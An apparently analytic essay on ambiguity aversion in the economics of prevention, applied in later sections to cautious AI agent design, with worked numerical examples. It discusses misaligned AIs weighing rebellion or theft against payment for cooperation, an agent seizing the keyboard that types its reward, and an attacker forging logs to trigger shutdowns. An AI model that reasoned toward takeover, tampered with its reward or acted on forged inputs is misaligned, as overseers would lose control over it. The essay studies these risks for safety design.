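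The ranking of nets above insurance depends on Buchak's assumption that the probability of the bad outcome is known and only the programme's effect is uncertain. If the probability were instead either 2% or 10%, and insurance removed a sixth of it, the reduction would be between a third of a percentage point and one and two-thirds points, with an average of one point. Leaving the good outcome aside, a worst-case donor would then value the world at −9 with the steady programme and about −8.3 with the insurance, so she would buy the insurance. If the baseline were a known 6% and the insurance's effect had the same range, she would value the world at −5 with the steady programme and about −5.7 with the insurance, so she would choose the steady programme.

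Buchak recognises the general point when she discusses splitting donations between charities. A donation that hedges against existing ambiguity can be worth more to an ambiguity-averse donor than one whose own effects are clear.

Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues against Buchak that choices affecting other people's welfare should maximise expected welfare, without risk aversion. If the same holds for ambiguity, a benevolent donor should behave like the benchmark, however much she dislikes unknown odds in her own affairs. Buchak leaves open whose attitudes a donor should adopt and whether to judge a gift by what one donor achieves or by what all donors achieve together.

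### The world's fate or one's own contribution

The last of these choices can change whether ambiguity aversion increases or decreases spending on prevention. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes aversion to ambiguity about how good the world will be from aversion to ambiguity about how much good one does.

The two extinction tables show how much depends on this. If the altruist had done nothing, the world would have been worth 0 where extinction was coming and 100 where humanity was safe. Subtracting these values gives the difference she makes:

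| | The effort makes the difference | The effort was unnecessary or fails |
|---|---|---|
| Proven project | 1 | 1 |
| Extinction effort | 100 | 0 |

The table is now the same whether the doubt concerns the danger or the remedy. In both cases, an altruist who dislikes ambiguity about her own contribution leans towards the project, even when the effort would guarantee humanity's survival.

Greaves and colleagues argue that the usual ambiguity-based case for preferring well-tested charities relies on this second kind of aversion. Donors know from trials roughly what mosquito nets achieve, while the effect of work to prevent extinction is largely guesswork. But how likely humanity is to die out is already extremely ambiguous, and they see no particular reason to think that such work makes the world's prospects more ambiguous rather than less.

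They also argue that aversion to ambiguity about one's own contribution conflicts with benevolence. Two people each bet on the color of a ball drawn from one of Ellsberg's urns, one on black and the other on red. A winning bet saves 10 lives if it is placed on the urn with known proportions, and slightly more if it is placed on the urn with unknown proportions. If each dislikes ambiguity about the lives she herself saves, each prefers the known urn. But if both choose the same urn, exactly one of them will win, so by choosing the known urn they save 10 lives for certain when they could have saved slightly more for certain. If they were instead averse to ambiguity about the total, neither would have a reason to avoid the unknown urn once the other had chosen it.

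Defenders of such donors can say that the donors also want their own lives to have meant something. Greaves and colleagues allow for that motive and do not claim it is always wrong, but they deny it is pure benevolence.

The same distinction applies to a government deciding how much to cut its own emissions. Cutting emissions does nothing to prevent a collapse if the three scientists who saw no chance of one are right, and a great deal if the most worried scientists are right. A planner who dislikes ambiguity about the world's climate gives more weight to the worried scientists and cuts emissions more, whereas one who dislikes ambiguity about what her own policy achieves gives more weight to the unworried ones and cuts emissions less.

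### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, as set out in the 1998 Wingspread Statement, calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established "some cause-and-effect relationships". Berger and colleagues describe their result as in the spirit of this principle, and conclude that deep uncertainty is no excuse for inaction.

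Read literally, the precautionary principle requires less than ambiguity aversion does, because an ambiguity-neutral planner also acts without waiting for proof. In the DICE model, she cuts emissions by 13% even if she is risk-neutral too.

On a stronger reading of the precautionary principle, lack of proof is itself a reason to do more. Ambiguity aversion supports this reading when the measure is to stop the suspect activity. Stopping helps exactly to the extent that the activity was harmful, so doubt about the harm is also doubt about the remedy. But a sea wall or a vaccine is separate from the cause of the danger, and people can be sure of the threat while doubting the protection. Ambiguity aversion then favours spending less, although the principle as worded makes no exception for such measures.

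Economists use "precaution" more narrowly. Courbage, Rey and Treich, in *Prevention and precaution*, treat prevention as static and precaution as dynamic, with information arriving over time. The 2025 edition of the chapter, by Courbage, Peter and colleagues, defines precaution as a response to limited present information that may become more complete.

In this sense, precaution can be worthwhile even for someone who is not averse to ambiguity. Suppose an activity has a 20% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 100, and giving it up costs 25. A risk-neutral planner who will learn nothing more carries on, because the expected loss is only 20. Now suppose that evidence will soon show whether the activity would cause the loss. Pausing until then costs 10, and staying stopped afterwards costs the other 15. The planner would stay stopped only if the evidence showed that the loss would occur,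 so pausing costs 13 on average. This is less than the expected loss of 20, so she pauses.

In Berger and colleagues' version of DICE, the planner finds out in 2100 whether the collapse has happened and learns nothing about its likelihood before then. They say it is unclear how much anyone can learn about such extreme events, and cite work by Ivan Rudik and by Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger that does include learning.

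## What the results imply for the design of cautious AI agents

Some computer scientists have proposed making AI agents cautious by having them plan for the worst model of the world that they still consider plausible. Such an agent follows the worst-case rule, so the economics of prevention can help predict its behavior. The proposals are meant to produce agents that leave unfamiliar things alone, but the same rule can make an agent intervene heavily if it knows less about the danger than about its own remedy.

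### Planning for the worst plausible model

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that earns rewards from an environment it does not fully understand. It keeps a set of possible models of that environment and updates the plausibility of each by Bayes' rule. Before acting, it selects models in order of plausibility, starting with the most plausible, until their combined plausibility exceeds a fraction β. It then applies the worst-case rule to those models, so β determines which ones the agent considers.

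Cohen and Hutter want the agent to avoid disasters that nobody anticipated. For any event that has never happened, such as the deletion of a company's only backup, the agent's models include one that matches the true environment until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. No observation made before the event can distinguish this model from the true one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering this model, so any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent picks another. If every plan has a worst-case value of zero, the agent leaves the decision to a mentor, who may be a person.

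The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time on its own is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the plausibility that the agent initially gives to the model with zero rewards. If w is 0.1%, this guarantee is 90% at β = 99.99% but zero at β = 99.9%. Guarding against a strange event therefore takes a β very close to 1, which also lets in many other remote models.

The agent also draws one model of the environment and one of the mentor at random from its beliefs. If the mentor would earn much more under those models than the agent's worst-case estimate of its own reward, the agent usually hands control to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. These results concern the long run and assume that the true environment is on the agent's list of possible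 environments. Nobody can compute the agent's plans unless that list is very simple.

The guarantee covers events that the agent's own choices set off, but the agent may still fail to stop a disaster already on its way. If a server fails for the first time during the agent's usual routine, the theorem still holds as long as the agent then hands over to the mentor.

### Robust planners

Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making*, apply the worst-case rule to real robots. Their planner starts from a trained model and considers every environment within a certain statistical distance of it. This distance can differ for each action in each situation. The planner works out the worst case for each action, turns it into a cost of ambiguity, and picks actions with probability proportional to

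q(a)·exp(−c(a) − k(a))

where q(a) is how strongly the planner's prior goals favour action a, c(a) is the action's ordinary cost and k(a) is its cost of ambiguity. If two actions differ only in that k is higher by 1 for one of them, the planner picks that one 37% as often.

Shafiei and colleagues trained a model of a small rover on data in which they had deliberately shifted the rover's recorded positions. The rover reached its goal without hitting an obstacle in every experiment when it used the robust planner, but with a planner that ignored ambiguity it crashed unless the shortest path happened to be clear. The ambiguity concerned the effects of the rover's own movements, and economists would expect ambiguity aversion to favour restraint in that case.

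Robust planners do less well in other settings. Beard, Butts and Gu (2023), in *Feeling Optimistic?*, simulated a sailing boat whose movements were highly unpredictable and found that planning for the worst case could fail. Their own planner, which uses a form of α-maxmin, performed better when they gave the best case more weight. They note that a robust agent may get stuck unless it plans far ahead, whereas a more optimistic one explores and can reach goals beyond its planning horizon.

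### A server that may be failing

The following example applies the economics of prevention to such an agent. It is an inference from that economics, and the numbers are invented.

An agent looks after a server whose logs show signs of a possible fault that would destroy data worth 100. It can wait, shut the server down, or ask an engineer, who can tell whether the fault is real. Asking costs 14 in staff time and lost service. If the fault is real, the engineer shuts the server down, but data worth 16 is lost before she does. The agent is risk-neutral, so it tries to minimize the expected loss.

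In the first case, the agent knows that a shutdown costs 24 but finds it equally plausible that the chance of a fault is 5% or 35%. In the second, it knows that the chance of a fault is 20% but not whether other systems depend on the server, so it finds it equally plausible that a shutdown costs 4 or 44. The table gives the expected loss from each option under the worst-case rule, and the sure loss that an agent using the smooth model with α = 0.05 would find as bad as that option.

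| Option | Average loss in either case | Fault unknown, smooth | Fault unknown, worst case | Shutdown cost unknown, smooth | Shutdown cost unknown, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 20 | 25.2 | 35 | 20 | 20 |
| Ask the engineer | 22 | 22.9 | 28 | 22.4 | 26 |
| Shut down | 24 | 24 | 24 | 32.7 | 44 |

An ambiguity-neutral agent waits in both cases. When the ambiguity is about the fault, the mildly ambiguity-averse agent asks the engineer, and the worst-case agent shuts the server down without asking. When the ambiguity is about the cost of a shutdown, both of these agents wait. The averages are the same in the two cases, but the worst-case agent ranks shutting down first among its options in the first case and last in the second.

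Ambiguity aversion can also keep an agent from intervening when an ambiguity-neutral agent would. If a shutdown cost either 0 or 36, its average cost would be 18, and the ambiguity-neutral agent would shut the server down, but both ambiguity-averse agents would still wait.

Cohen and Hutter's agent should behave similarly. If its mentor has often shut servers down, a shutdown is familiar, and the agent becomes more likely to choose it as it grows more pessimistic about faults. If nobody has ever shut this server down, the agent considers a model in which doing so ends all reward, so it waits or hands control to its mentor.

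### Questions for a designer

A designer has to choose whether the agent judges its actions by the total loss or by the difference they make compared with waiting. The worst-case agent above uses the total loss, so it shuts the server down when the uncertainty is about the fault. If it used the difference instead, waiting would score zero by definition and shutting down would either lose 19 or save 11, so it would wait. Greaves and colleagues drew the same distinction for donors.

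An agent that judges actions by the difference they make is restrained, and can be extremely so. Suppose the chance of a fault is equally likely to be 20% or 90%. Waiting has an average loss of 55, against 24 for a shutdown. But in the milder scenario, a shutdown is worse than waiting by 4, and asking the engineer is worse by 2. An agent that judges each action by the worst difference it could make therefore does nothing.

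The designer also needs to know which quantity the agent is unsure of, and to use a robust planner she must state that uncertainty as a number. In Shafiei and colleagues' planner, each action has its own allowance for ambiguity. A designer who gives waiting a small allowance because the agent has waited many times without trouble is assuming that those waits are good evidence about a server whose logs have just changed.

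The losses in the table may fall on different people. Suppose a shutdown costs 24, of which the company that runs the agent bears 4 and customers who share the server bear 20. An agent that counts only its operator's losses shuts the server down whatever its attitude to ambiguity, since 4 is less than 20. An agent may therefore look very cautious because it ignores other people's losses.

An agent's attitude to uncertainty also has to come from someone. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán consider matching agents to their users' risk attitudes, and find some ways of eliciting those attitudes much more reliable than others. Attitudes to ambiguity would be harder to copy, because they reversed in the Rotterdam experiment as losses became more likely. Users' answers about small risks would therefore be a poor guide to what they want when a serious fault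 is probable.

Whether asking a person helps depends on what she can find out. The engineer in the table can check for the fault, and the worst-case agent would ask her if doing so cost less than 10. If she could see only the same logs as the agent, asking her would add to the cost without showing whether there was a fault.

Asking has a less obvious problem. Suppose the engineer cannot check for the fault but can say which of the two scenarios is true. The table shows the most each agent would pay to know.

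| What the agent does not know | Ambiguity-neutral | Smooth model | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault | 5.5 | 7.3 | 0 |
| Cost of a shutdown | 8 | 6.4 | 0 |

The worst-case agent places no value on an answer because it expects to hear that the bad scenario is true, and it has already chosen the best action for that scenario. Mild ambiguity aversion raises the value of an answer when waiting is the ambiguous option and lowers it when waiting is safe. A designer therefore cannot count on pessimism to make an agent consult people. Cohen and Hutter's agent decides when to ask by a separate rule that uses random draws from its beliefs, because pessimism alone discourages exploration.

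### Risk-averse AIs

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from a research organisation, seeks safety through risk aversion. It concerns AIs that turn out to have goals their developers did not intend and that might try to escape human control. Developers would train AIs to get less and less value from each extra dollar or unit of computing power, and would pay them for their work. Even if its goals were wrong, such an AI would then prefer a probable small payment to a less probable takeover. In one example, its utility is

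u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is its wealth in dollars. Suppose it thinks that a rebellion would succeed half the time and win it almost unlimited resources, worth a utility of 1, and would otherwise leave it with nothing. It thinks there is a 51% chance that people would keep a promise to pay it x dollars. It cooperates if 0.51·u(x) exceeds 0.5, which requires about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day if it discounts future payments at 10% a year.

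More risk aversion does not always make an AI safer here either. Forethought notes that a very risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With this form of utility, the AI prefers stealing once its coefficient of risk aversion rises from 0.01 to above about 0.07.

Forethought's example uses known probabilities. If the AI were also ambiguity-averse, its choice would depend on which probability was ambiguous. Suppose the chance of a successful rebellion is between 30% and 70%, while the chance of payment is known to be 51%. An AI that assumes the worst case uses 30% and cooperates for about $89. Now suppose rebellion has a known 50% chance of success, while the chance of payment is between 31% and 71%. Like the buyer who doubts her insurer, the AI assumes the lowest chance of payment, 31%. Its utility can never exceed 1, so no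 payment can persuade it to cooperate.

This further supports Forethought's advice that developers make public commitments and build a long record of honouring them. That record would raise the AI's estimate of the chance of payment and also narrow the range of chances it finds plausible.

Developers would have to train caution with low-stakes gambles and hope that it carries over to enormous stakes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor et al., 2026) studies this problem by using several methods to make a language model, Qwen3-8B, choose cautiously when little is at stake. Anyone who trained ambiguity aversion into a model with bets on urns would also have to ask whether it carried over to higher stakes, and from bets to decisions about preventing harm.

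### What slow learning costs

An agent that represents ambiguity with a set of probabilities needs more evidence before the set is narrow enough to act on. Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory*, measured this drawback with simulated players who bet on a coin of unknown bias. In each game, a player saw four tosses, then bet on the fifth or abstained. Each test consisted of 1,000 games with the same coin.

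The benchmark player starts with a single flat distribution over the possible biases of the coin. Other players start with a set of distributions, ranging from one that strongly favors tails to one that strongly favors heads. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, the benchmark player puts the chance of heads at 93%, while estimates from the set range from 20% to 98%. If a bet on heads is worth making only when that chance is above 55%, the benchmark player bets. A worst-case player abstains, because a bet on either side loses money on average under at least one distribution in its set. If heads kept coming up 96% of the time, the worst-case player would need about 130 tosses before it bet.

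Among the players with sets, those following the worst-case rule earned the least for every coin, because they abstained from bets on which others could reliably profit. Despite their caution, they also ended up with a net loss more often than the benchmark player, because they made too little profit to offset their unlucky bets.

Faster learning rules have not removed this disadvantage. Radzvilas and colleagues tried one from Dempster–Shafer theory, a different way of combining evidence, and the results were almost identical. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, tried a rule that discards any distribution under which the evidence was much less likely than under the best-fitting one. Even with a decision rule that favoured the best case, the players did no better than with ordinary updating and still did worse than the benchmark player.

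These simulations may understate how much a real agent would lose by being cautious, because the players saw every toss whether or not they bet. An agent that never shuts a server down may never find out what a shutdown does, so its uncertainty can last indefinitely. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this problem by learning from what happens when the mentor acts.

In another way, the simulations overstate what players lose by abstaining, because no single bet could lose more than 1 and players always had enough money for the next one. Abstaining early on is worth more when one mistake can destroy something irreplaceable. Radzvilas and colleagues accept that fast learning is not always an advantage, but their example does not work. They suggest that abstainers would gain if players also had to guess the share of heads in the whole test, because the benchmark player would be confident that it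 was about half. In fact, a flat distribution over the coin's bias makes every share equally likely.

### Ambiguity attitudes in language models

Developers who want an ambiguity-averse language model may already have one, at least by the simplest test. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models Ellsberg's choice between an urn with known odds and one with unknown odds, for prizes of various sizes. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, far more consistently than people usually do. Steering towards sadness by one of two methods brought Qwen3-4B and a version of Olmo3-7B closer to ambiguity neutrality.

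A nearly perfect preference for the known urn does not show how strong the aversion is. When the prizes are equal, a model that would give up one cent to avoid the unknown urn makes the same choice as one that would give up half the prize. The test also involves gains instead of losses, and Ellsberg's problem may appear many times in the models' training text. To predict how a model would behave as an agent, researchers would need to offer it precautions like those in the server example and vary whether the danger or the remedy was uncertain.

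### Ambiguity aversion as a safety property

The main argument for building ambiguity aversion into an agent is that its designers cannot list everything it should avoid. Cohen and Hutter describe an agent whose reward is a number that someone types at a keyboard. The agent may be unsure whether its aim is to satisfy the people who type the number or to obtain a high number. An agent that averages over its models might seize the keyboard to find out, but one that plans for the worst case would not, because seizing the keyboard is worth little if the aim is to satisfy people. Cohen and Hutter offer this example as informal motivation, not as a proof.

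In that case the agent is unsure what its own action will do but understands what happens if it leaves the keyboard alone, so ambiguity aversion helps. Critics can answer that the agents people most want to restrain may be those that suspect a serious danger and have a drastic remedy available. Ambiguity aversion pushes such agents towards drastic action if they are sure the remedy works. Extreme pessimism can also make an agent useless, and Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

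A worst-case agent is also easier to manipulate. Suppose the agent in the server example puts the chance of a fault at either 5% or 20%, and an attacker forges a log entry that raises the higher figure to 30%. The ambiguity-neutral agent still waits, because its average estimate rises only from 12.5% to 17.5%. The worst-case agent switches from waiting to shutting the server down. An attacker who wanted the agent to do nothing during a real fault could instead make it less certain what a shutdown would cost.

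Designers who mainly want restraint can penalize intrusive actions directly. In the server example, suppose the designer adds a penalty of 15 to any shutdown that the engineer has not ordered. The worst-case agent then asks the engineer when the chance of a fault is unknown, with a worst-case loss of 28, and still waits when the loss from a shutdown is unknown. The penalty works well only while the engineer is available. If nobody can answer, the agent keeps waiting until its highest estimate of the chance of a fault passes 39%.
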